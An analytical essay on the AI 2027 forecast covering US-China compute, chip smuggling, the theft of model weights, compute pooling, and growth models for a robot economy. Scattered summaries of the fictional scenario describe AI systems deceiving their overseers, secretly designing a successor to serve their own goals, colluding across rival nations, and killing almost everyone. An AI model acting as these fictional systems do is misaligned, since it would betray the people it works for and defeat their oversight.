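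The AI Futures Project published *Why America Wins* after many readers said the scenario underestimated China. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, and projects that these shares will stay about the same through 2027. The US share is consistent with a later estimate from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

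In the scenario, China holds about 12% of world compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100e, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in a footnote where the increase comes from.

| New chips in China, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Number | H100e | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 30% |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 53% |
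| Legal imports such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 17% |

Huawei provides more than half of the increase, but the AI Futures Project says that its chips then relied on wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print circuits, from TSMC, and that Huawei would have to smuggle them as sanctions tightened. Most of China's new compute in this forecast therefore depends on a foreign company, and the United States could reduce it by enforcing its own rules better.

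The group also gives a reason to expect the national gap to last. It estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies were adding 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies, slightly more than their fivefold lead in existing compute.

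### From a fivefold gap to a lead of months

*Why America Wins* puts China only 3 to 6 months behind, despite the fivefold national gap in compute, because it compares the largest single projects. In 2025 Google had about 15% of the world's compute, not all of it used for AI, while OpenAI had 5-10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The AI Futures Project assumes that the Chinese government starts pooling compute in 2026 and brings two thirds of China's 15% share of the world's compute into one project by 2027. American compute stays divided, though the leading company's share grows to 15-20% of the world total.

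The table shows how much the result depends on pooling. The cases in which China pools everything or only 40% vary the group's assumptions, and the American pooling comes from the scenario's slowdown ending.

| Case | China's largest project, share of world compute | Largest US project, share of world compute | US project as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries, for comparison | 15% | 75% | 5 |
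| China pools two thirds (the group's forecast) | 10% | 15-20% | 1.5-2 |
| China pools everything | 15% | 15-20% | 1-1.3 |
| China pools 40% | 6% | 15-20% | 2.5-3.3 |
| Both countries pool | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The group calls its assumptions conservative because they let China pool compute quickly and smuggle chips as easily as before, while the United States hardly pools at all. That is fair for the compute comparison, but the same assumptions also make the race in the story close. If the Chinese government moved slowly, its best company would be several times further behind.

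The group does not show how it turns the ratio into months, but Dean's growth rates give a similar answer. He expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the Chinese project's compute grows at the same rate, it reaches the leader's current level after about 4 months when the gap is 1.5-fold and about 7 months when it is twofold. If both projects also have algorithms that improve threefold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, the delay falls to between 2 and 4 months.

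A government project might also gain by having no customers to serve. Dean's forecast suggests this gain would be small, because he expects the leading American company to cut the share of its compute that serves customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. The share used for research experiments would rise from 4% to 35%. Even if DeepCent used all of its 10% of world compute on its own AI, OpenBrain would still have 12-17% of world compute left after serving customers and monitoring its systems.

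### China builds a Centralized Development Zone

In *AI 2027*, China pools its compute before the United States does. China's General Secretary had preferred manufacturing to software, but in mid-2026 he accepts that the country is falling behind and begins to nationalize AI research. Companies first share ideas, then models and data centres, until the best researchers work in one collective led by DeepCent.

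The Chinese government also creates a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a very large data centre, offices and guarded housing. The CDZ protects chips and researchers, and is separate from the special economic zones that appear later in the story.

The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute at the start. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations or is spread across many small clusters. The CDZ gets more than 80% of new chips, rising to more than 90% by the end of 2026. By February 2027 the site has 40% of the country's AI compute, about 2 million H100e drawing 2 gigawatts. In August it has 60%, about 5 million H100e drawing 4 gigawatts.

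In AI 2027's main text, almost all of China's compute works for DeepCent by August, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's footnotes put the share at 75%, with 60% in the CDZ and 15% at less secure sites. On those figures, DeepCent would have about 6 million H100e, or 7-8% of the world's stock, rather than the 10% that the story compares with OpenBrain's 20%. OpenBrain would then have a little over 2.5 times as much compute as DeepCent, not twice as much.

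### The theft of Agent-2

In AI 2027, China has too little compute to keep up, so its leaders plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They think they may get only one chance and wonder whether to take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they take Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The thieves use an insider's access to copy roughly 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, finishing in less than two hours.

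OpenBrain notices the transfer and tells the White House, which places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the CDZ has cut its outside connections. The group considers such a theft realistic, and states in a summary of *AI 2027* that no American AI project is on track to be secure against state spies by 2027.

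In AI 2027, China still trails the United States after stealing Agent-2. DeepCent has roughly half of OpenBrain's processing power, spread across more chips of several types, which are hard to connect and program. Agent-2 helps DeepCent's engineers solve much of this problem within about a month. By August, however, AI speeds up algorithmic research 10-fold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain, compared with human researchers working alone. OpenBrain has also closed most of the connections through which a thief could copy its newer models, so DeepCent has to train its own.

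In AI 2027, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months in mid-2026 and by two months in August 2027, but the technical gap widens because AI speeds up research. In 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 to 2 times faster, so six months of its work equals 9 to 12 months of human-only progress on algorithms. By mid-2027 its research is 10 to 25 times faster, so two months equals 20 to 50 months. Theft therefore shortens China's delay in calendar time, but OpenBrain's larger stock of chips continues to widen its technical lead.

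### Contracts before consolidation in the United States

In *AI 2027*, the American government gains control gradually, through a contract with one company, OpenBrain. In late 2026 the Defense Department pays it for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside normal procurement rules, but are not confident the government would choose it.

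When officials see Agent-2 in February 2027, someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. The President's advisers reply that this would ruin a successful company, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. These requirements come too late to stop the theft. In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreign employees and people sympathetic to AI safety.

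By August OpenBrain has 20% of world compute, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. The White House prepares a plan to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%. It also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres.

In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against its developers. The government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea after employees protest. The government now shares control of OpenBrain without owning it, while rival companies still own most American compute. In the race ending, the committee then votes to keep using Agent-4.

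### How the government pools American compute

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6-4 to slow down and then shuts off Agent-4. The safer replacement speeds up algorithmic research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so DeepCent catches up. In November 2027, the President tries to restore the US lead by using the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five leading companies that trail OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

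In AI 2027, taking compute from trailing companies raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The United States has another 20% of world compute, which the scenario leaves out because it is in small clusters, runs essential services or would be hard to secure. Dean forecasts that the AI projects at Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta will use 45% of world compute at the end of 2027. Giving OpenBrain another 30 percentage points would therefore take about two thirds of the compute those four projects use.

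The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies put government orders first and direct scarce materials to defence uses, but the power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The act alone would be a weak basis for forcing a company to sell its data centres to a competitor. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this problem by assuming that the companies' leaders cooperate. In what AI 2027 calls soft nationalization, the leaders accept token payments, don't sue, and join a new management that they share with government officials. A single company that refused could probably delay the transfer for longer than the weeks it takes in the story.

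Pooling gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute, though in December 2027 their AI systems are about equally capable. The Chinese government fears that OpenBrain will soon build an insurmountable lead, because AI systems do the research in both countries and China can no longer rely on brilliant human researchers to make up for missing chips. It considers both war and a treaty to slow the two projects. In this ending the United States gives up its time lead to work on safety, which it can do only because it still has far more chips.

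### Can China make its own chips?

The AI Futures Project argues that China can't catch up in chipmaking soon enough to matter in 2027. Chips from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer whose progress encouraged Aschenbrenner, still perform worse, and more of them are faulty. The group expects China to need many years to build the EUV machines that TSMC relies on. Dean estimates that Chinese chips will be about three years behind Nvidia's in late 2027.

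In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a reader on the online forum LessWrong wrote that the forecast's section on chip production "basically completely ignores China" and pointed to a new Huawei system, CloudMatrix 384. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough to work on a single large AI model. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gave its speed as 300 petaflops, or 300 million billion calculations a second, compared with 180 petaflops for Nvidia's comparable NVL72, which links 72 chips.

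CloudMatrix matters for this scenario because OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI at many times human thinking speed, and only closely linked chips can run a very large model that fast. Before April 2025 it was unclear whether a Chinese company could build such a system. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged CloudMatrix a direct competitor to Nvidia's system, and better by some measures, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. However, the links between its chips carry data less than half as fast as Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

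Huawei gets this performance by using many more chips and much more electricity. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reported that Huawei's system uses four times the power of Nvidia's and delivers 2.3 times less performance per watt. Patel and colleagues put the efficiency gap at 2.6 times. China has enough electricity that it could accept this inefficiency. Cost is a larger problem because, as the AI Futures Project noted, Huawei needs about twice the wafer and memory area to match Nvidia. Huawei was also buying the wafers from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea, and Chinese replacements would probably raise the cost further.

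One of the forecasters replied in the LessWrong discussion that the forecast did include Chinese production and that CloudMatrix didn't change its conclusion. Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. Together, these differences give American companies 8 to 10 times as much new compute, if Chinese companies buy only Huawei's chips.

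The critic was right about the production section. Dean derives world growth mainly from TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and considers Chinese chips only when he divides up the total. The scenario's footnote does count Huawei's output, but its arithmetic needs checking. At 300 petaflops for 384 chips, each 910C delivers about 0.78 petaflops, compared with about 1 for an H100. Two million 910Cs would then equal about 1.6 million H100e, twice the 800,000 in the footnote.

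The footnote's total makes sense if it counts processor dies, the separate pieces of silicon, because each 910C contains two. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that Huawei had imported enough parts for 1.1 million 910Cs, or about 860,000 H100e. If the footnote means two million finished chips, China would have about 15% of world compute in mid-2026 instead of 12%. That would bring the scenario into line with *Why America Wins*, where the leading American project still has more compute than the Chinese one.

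Epoch AI has since identified high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's production and expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. This supports the forecasters' reply, but they should still have analyzed Chinese factories.

Taiwan is a more serious gap in the scenario. In the story, TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and some Chinese leaders want to blockade or invade the island, but China doesn't attack in 2027. A reader of *Why America Wins* was surprised that the group had not considered an invasion in 2025 or 2026. Dean expects the world's stock of compute to grow from 40 million to 100 million H100e during 2027, so if TSMC were lost that year, the United States would lose most of its planned growth. China would also lose its smuggled chips and wafers, and the United States would keep its larger existing stock.

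### Electricity and researchers

The AI Futures Project argues that China's advantage in electricity also matters little by 2027-28, because a country needs chips before it can use the power for AI. It expects the United States to find enough power. Dean estimates that American AI data centres will need 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. That percentage understates the demand, because power plants don't all run at full output. American plants produce about 480 gigawatts on average, so data centres running continuously at 50 gigawatts would use about 10% of that. Fifty gigawatts is a large increase for a few years, but it is half of what Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster to need in 2030.

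Other critics thought that China's researchers could make up for the country's shortage of chips. China has four times the American population and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The group replies that ideas for better algorithms spread quickly between companies through published papers, spying and hiring, so neither country can keep a large advantage in them. It also thinks the United States is probably ahead, partly because it attracts researchers from everywhere. A reader asked whether deportations of foreign researchers might weaken that advantage.

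The group's main argument is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of the intelligence explosion, AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000, and each AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the number of chips available for experiments stays the same. The group says a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in human talent would matter very little by comparison. It also says that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

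This comparison understates the effect of talent before AI takes over research. If a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress 25 times as fast, the speed of progress grows roughly as the workforce to the power of 0.47, assuming the same relationship holds at every size. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it about 1.9 times as fast. These effects are large enough to matter beside a compute advantage of 1.5 to 2 times. The estimates may be too high, because the model's AI workers are better than ordinary researchers as well as more numerous.

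The group's answer is much stronger for the period after automation, because a project with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers gains little from a few thousand more people.

### If the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project concedes that its argument depends on timing, because China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s. If export controls are enforced as weakly as they were in 2025, it expects the American lead to shrink to near zero by 2030 and thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s. Strict controls that also covered key equipment and components could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s and keep the United States well ahead past 2035.

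The group therefore considers enforcing chip controls the most important issue for anyone who wants the United States to win, though its greatest concern is losing control of AI, and it would prefer both countries to stop racing. The US agency that enforces the controls had a budget of about $200 million. The group cites a proposal to improve enforcement for $57 million, and thinks a few hundred million dollars would be enough to win the race decisively. Its forecasts don't justify that much confidence, because money for inspectors would not prevent China from eventually developing its own EUV machines.

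The group's own dates are a reason to take the 2030s seriously. *AI 2027* describes a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's median date for one was 2030 when the story came out. He therefore gave about even odds to a later date, by which time he and his colleagues expected almost no American lead if controls stayed as loose as in 2025. In July 2025 the group moved the median of its forecast back by another year and a half, while still treating 2027 as a serious possibility.

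## Robots and special economic zones in AI 2027, and how fast a robot economy could grow

Both endings of *AI 2027* continue past the intelligence explosion to about 2030, and in each ending the United States and China build robots and weapons as fast as they can. China's factories ought to matter most at this stage. The United States has the better AI by then, but turning the AI's designs into machines takes steel, motors, machine tools and assembly workers.

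### Robots in the race ending

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superintelligent system called Agent-5 in December 2027. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has persuaded the US military that China is using AI to develop new drones, hypersonic missiles and a nuclear first strike, and Chinese AI systems are making the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up networks of special economic zones where AI plans production, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory.

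Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is about 18 times the number of industrial robots the International Federation of Robotics expects companies to install worldwide in 2026, although AI 2027 probably counts a wider range of machines.

In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms build-up and replace both countries' AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Officials believe it will serve both countries, but Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have secretly designed it to serve their own goals. Consensus-1 fills the existing zones, new zones around the world and large parts of the ocean with factories. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, so neither country wins, regardless of which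 had more factories.

### Robots in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the US and China announce special economic zones in February 2028, two months before OpenBrain has superintelligence. OpenBrain's best system in February, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-3 sets out several strategies for the President, including a compromise with China, and he chooses to race for an outright victory.

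In *AI 2027*, the fictional AI company OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and can buy a tenth of US car factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that the purchased factories could make 100,000 robots a month. It projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year, including humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment.

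Making one robot for each car is a modest assumption, since a car weighs about two tons and most of the robots would be much lighter. The tenfold increase within about four months is harder to believe. It would require either converting every car factory in the country at the same rate of one robot per car, or making ten robots for each car. AI 2027 acknowledges that no country has converted its assembly lines that quickly, but considers it plausible because almost a million superintelligent AI systems would supervise the work, talking to every worker and supplier at once.

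In AI 2027, the special economic zones are running by May 2028, and the new robots are at least as dexterous as people in most movements. Many are fixed machine tools rather than humanoids. The Pentagon gets the first robots, but the robot army is still much smaller than the human armies.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the United States | December 2027 | April 2028 |
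| Special economic zones in both countries | by mid-2028 | announced February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | projected for mid-2028 |
| Agreement between the countries | 2029, a joint AI replaces both sides' systems | July 2028, a treaty that a joint AI enforces |
| Final outcome | AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | a coup in China around 2030, then a US-led world government |

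In AI 2027, the slowdown ending has less capable AI than the race ending but gets its robots about half a year sooner. A footnote to the race ending may explain part of the difference. Agent-5 prioritizes avoiding detection and failure over speed, so it expands slowly enough to keep people's trust.

In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, betrays its own government. It privately admits to the American system, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China and would rather pursue its own research and accumulate resources. The two AIs divide the resources of space, and Safer-4 gets most of them because the American side is more powerful. DeepCent-2 agrees to let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. The AIs then write a treaty that gives both governments most of what they want and secretly enforces the AIs' bargain. When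 pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the government's response, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections.

Kokotajlo doesn't regard this ending as a plan. In September 2025 he told podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that it was a "terrifying path", because it relies on developers solving the problem of AI loyalty at the last minute.

### Why China's factories don't affect either ending

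AI 2027 gives no separate robot figures for China, and it estimates how many robots converted car factories could make only for American plants. China made about 31 million vehicles in 2024, roughly three times as many as the United States. If a tenth of Chinese car factories switched to making robots at the same rate, they would make about 260,000 a month. China has had special economic zones since 1980, Shenzhen being the best known. AI 2027 assumes that both governments can set up zones at the same time and run them equally well.

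In the race ending of AI 2027, the American lead over DeepCent is only three months in November 2027. If the robot economy doubles in a year, starting three months earlier adds only 19% more output, far less than China's threefold advantage in car production. The quality of the designs could matter more. In mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond any human genius, and its factory designs are generations ahead of existing ones, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. But AI 2027 doesn't estimate how many extra factories a better design would add, so it leaves open whether China's industrial base could have offset the American lead.

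The slowdown ending depends on two other American advantages. The first is better AI, which comes from pooling American chips. In February 2028, AI speeds up research 200-fold at OpenBrain and 150-fold at DeepCent, while American cyberattacks slow China's AI progress by 40%. The second is that China fails to make its AI loyal. If DeepCent-2 had served the Chinese government, the two governments would have bargained with each other in July 2028, and China's factories and weapons would have strengthened its position.

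### Doubling times in AI 2027

AI 2027 estimates that the economy in the special economic zones would double in about a year if it had to make everything it used. Trade makes growth faster because, while the zones are small, they can buy materials, parts and used equipment from the much larger human economy.

The one-year figure rests mainly on a comparison of weights in an appendix to *AI 2027*. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. If it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet, it would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory can make 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it can make its own weight in cars in about five months.

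That calculation leaves out most of the production chain. A car factory mostly assembles parts from other companies, whose plants, steel mills and mines would also have to double. Machine tools are also harder to make than cars of the same weight. AI 2027 treats the result as a rough guide and allows for much faster growth later, because some plants and insects double in weeks and algae in hours. In the scenario, growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would cut today's doubling time of roughly 20 years to seven or eight months.

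In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that AI would learn to operate robots very quickly and that producing enough of them would be more of a bottleneck. He expects unskilled people to do much of the early work, with a superintelligence watching through their phones and telling them where each part goes.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate these speeds more systematically. They expect physical growth to start after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but building millions of robots would take years. Robots also improve more slowly than AI. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, while AI algorithms take a year or less.

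**AI-directed human labour.** Before there are enough robots, AI could tell people how to work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Individual workers could become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better planning could make organizations about three times as productive, the gap between top firms and average ones.
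- The number of manual workers could double as office workers lose their jobs and move to physical work.

The three effects multiply to twelve, rounded down to ten. The effects may overlap, because well-run firms tend to have good workers. A plant that already runs day and night also can't employ twice as many people without more machines. A tenfold gain therefore looks high for the first year or two. In a US-China race, this stage would favour the country with more factories and factory workers, provided its AI was good enough to direct them.

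When machines can do every physical task, robot factories can build more machines without people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the first doubling of such a robot stock would take. One estimate starts from American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that production had been new factories and equipment, the manufacturers' stock of them would have doubled in about two years. AI management might make this two to four times faster.

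The other estimate is how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would earn back its price in five months. That price assumes the robot maker can use existing factories. Building new ones within months would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour lowers it again.

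Both methods give an early doubling time of about one year. They are rough enough that one passage of the appendix instead puts it "on the order of a few years". The last doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

Growth would speed up as producers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the costs of chemicals, electronics, energy and other products that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the stock would double three times in three years, three more times in the next 18 months, and three more times in the nine months after that. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years, but physical limits would end the pattern before then.

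**Nanotechnology.** Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones because they have more surface area, relative to their size, for taking in materials. Davidson and Hadshar expect engineers or AI systems to design ever smaller machines, eventually reaching the scale of molecules. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines complex enough to rebuild an economy could double.

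They check this by asking how far robot production could expand. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as human bodies, there could be 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as companies have made so far. Under their middle estimate of how much production speeds up with experience, the robot population's doubling time would fall a thousandfold over that expansion, from a year to a few hours. This extrapolates far beyond any data, and one type of equipment that improved more slowly could hold up everything else.

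According to the note, an industrial explosion would also rapidly increase the supply of energy and chips, so a country behind in AI but ahead in robots might use its factories to reduce the compute gap.

### Binder's input-output calculation

The weight of a Tesla factory and the value of manufacturing equipment leave out parts of the supply chain. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, uses official data on the whole chain. It starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

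A simple example shows how to calculate a growth rate from such data. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine in a steel plant makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine factory makes two new machines a year, and each new machine contains 5 tonnes of steel. Robots do all the work, nothing wears out, and new machines start work the following year. The economy has 100 machines and puts half in each sector.

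| Year | Machines at the start | Steel made and used (tonnes) | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 2,000 | 400 |

Output doubles every year because the steel plants make exactly what the machine factories need. If 80 machines worked in machine factories and 20 in steel plants, the plants would make only 200 tonnes of steel, enough for 40 new machines, and the economy would grow by 40% instead of 100%. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate for any number of industries.

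The growth rate can also be calculated from the machine time needed to make a new machine. Each one takes a year of machine time, half in the machine factory and half in the steel plant, so the stock can grow by 100% a year. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, the stock would grow by 90% a year and double in about 13 months.

For many industries, economists write the same balance as

*x* = *Ax* + (*g* + *d*)*Bx*

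Here *x* lists each industry's output, *A* gives the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, and *B* gives the equipment and buildings it needs per unit of output. Equipment and buildings wear out at rate *d*, and the economy grows at rate *g*. The answer is the largest *g* for which some combination of outputs satisfies the equation.

Binder finds that the 2017 American economy could double its output about every year if machines did all the work. Allowing for factory construction lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Data from other rich countries give similar results. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times more expensive hardly changes the growth rate. In the two-sector example, if every machine also needed a robot that took 0.02 machine-years to build, growth would fall from 100% to 98%, and if the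 robot took 0.2 machine-years, growth would still be 83%.

Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because extra machines would have no one to run them. An automated economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double its production every 20 months.

The calculation assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Binder thinks current systems are not close to this. He argues that such an AI could also run robots, because remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, which suggests that control has been the main obstacle. Grant-Chapman and colleagues' findings on humanoids also suggest this.

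Binder assumes no new technology, which makes his estimate cautious in that respect. In the third part of a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets producers choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and methods suited to cheap robot labour, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

AI 2027, Davidson and Hadshar, and Binder all estimate a doubling time of roughly a year, but their estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their comparison of factory output with factory cost, and the AI 2027 team says it basically agrees with an earlier Forethought report. Binder's estimate is the strongest because it counts the suppliers. However, it gives a maximum growth rate for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which neither the United States nor China has.

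### Why the first doubling takes several years

The number of robots could double every year and still make little difference at first, because there would be so few of them. Binder models the transition with a simplified set of 71 industries and finds that the whole economy would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise.

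The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains a simpler model, in which the existing economy sends a fixed share of its output to the automated sector each year and that sector reinvests everything it makes. The time until total output has doubled is

*T* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*) / *g*

where *g* is the automated sector's growth rate, *v* the capital needed for each unit of yearly output and *s* the share of output that the old economy sends. Suppose automated production doubles every year, which makes *g* 0.69, and each dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of capital. An economy that sends 10% of its output doubles in 4.4 years. One that sends 20% takes 3.5 years, and one that sends 40% takes 2.6 years.

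Each doubling of the share saves slightly less than a year. This could favour China, which invests about 40% of its output, compared with a little over 20% in the United States. China's government could redirect existing investment towards robots without asking people to consume less. China also builds power plants much faster than the United States, which matters because electricity is one of the slower parts of Binder's transition.

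AI 2027 forecasts faster growth than this, with its zones producing robots at a rate of 12 million a year within about a year of superintelligence. Binder leaves superintelligence out of his model. A much more capable planner might shorten the transition, but neither Binder nor AI 2027 calculates by how much.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. He expects this to decide military power, since an automated country could make far more drones and artillery shells than its rivals without needing workers or many soldiers. Even a country with a small population could outproduce a much larger one.

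The factor of four applies to the automated sectors of equally large countries, once those sectors are large. During the transition, a head start gives a smaller advantage. In the simple model above, the leader's total output doubles after 4.4 years. By then, an equally large country that started two years later has grown by about 21%, so the leader produces about 1.65 times as much. Because China's manufacturing sector is roughly 1.7 times as large as America's, a two-year American lead would at that point only roughly cancel China's initial advantage in manufacturing.

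In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls the work speculative and tentative. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the leader's relative advantage stays fixed. Davidson argues that growth rates may keep rising after AGI, in which case the leader would always grow faster than a follower at an earlier stage.

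The table illustrates this with two countries of equal size, one starting a year after the other. Both follow Davidson and Hadshar's middle estimate, in which growth becomes twice as fast after every three doublings.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's latest doubling time | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's share of the two countries' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 2 | 67% |
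| 4.5 | 6 months | 4 | 80% |
| 5.25 | 3 months | 11 | 92% |
| 5.6 | 6.5 weeks | 45 | 98% |
| 5.8 | about 3 weeks | 215 | 99.5% |

If doubling had continued to take a year, the leader's share would have stayed at 67%. Davidson concludes that one country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. According to Forethought's summary of his argument, this could happen only if the country was trying hard to do it. A leader that sold its robots and AI freely would help other countries catch up. Davidson considers trade, the spread of technology between countries and the resources of space, but sets aside the possibility that others would use force to stop the leader.

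Most of the leader's gain in the table comes in the last few months, when doubling takes weeks. If land, energy or equipment kept the doubling time from falling below six months, the leader's advantage would not exceed fourfold. The argument is therefore much stronger if the later, more speculative stages of the industrial explosion happen.

A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world, given a head start of years or perhaps months. The reader argued that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did all the sensitive research and no human employee knew the secrets. This assumed that other countries would not attack or impose a very strong trade embargo. That condition is hard for the United States to meet, because China supplies many of the parts and materials a robot build-up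 would use and could stop selling them.

### Objections to explosive growth

Most factories take one or two years to build, and even very capable AI could not eliminate construction time. Binder includes construction delays and still gets a doubling time under two years. Davidson and Hadshar note that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in less than a year. AI 2027 assumes a much faster pace, with industry converting about five times as fast as in the Second World War. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached its peak rate of about one aircraft an hour in 1944. Doing that five times as fast would take about seven months, which fits the race ending's schedule, but the plant would have to receive its machine tools on time while every other converted factory was ordering them too.

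**Some tasks may resist automation.** The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks. Total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks, so the tasks that improve least limit growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is more than four doublings, probably enough to settle a military contest. His argument requires that the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, so it is weaker for tasks done by a few specialists, such as building the machines that make advanced chips.

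Jones and Tonetti's limit also covers the whole economy, including services such as childcare, while Binder measures only physical output. Slow progress in childcare would hold down total economic growth without slowing the production of robots or weapons.

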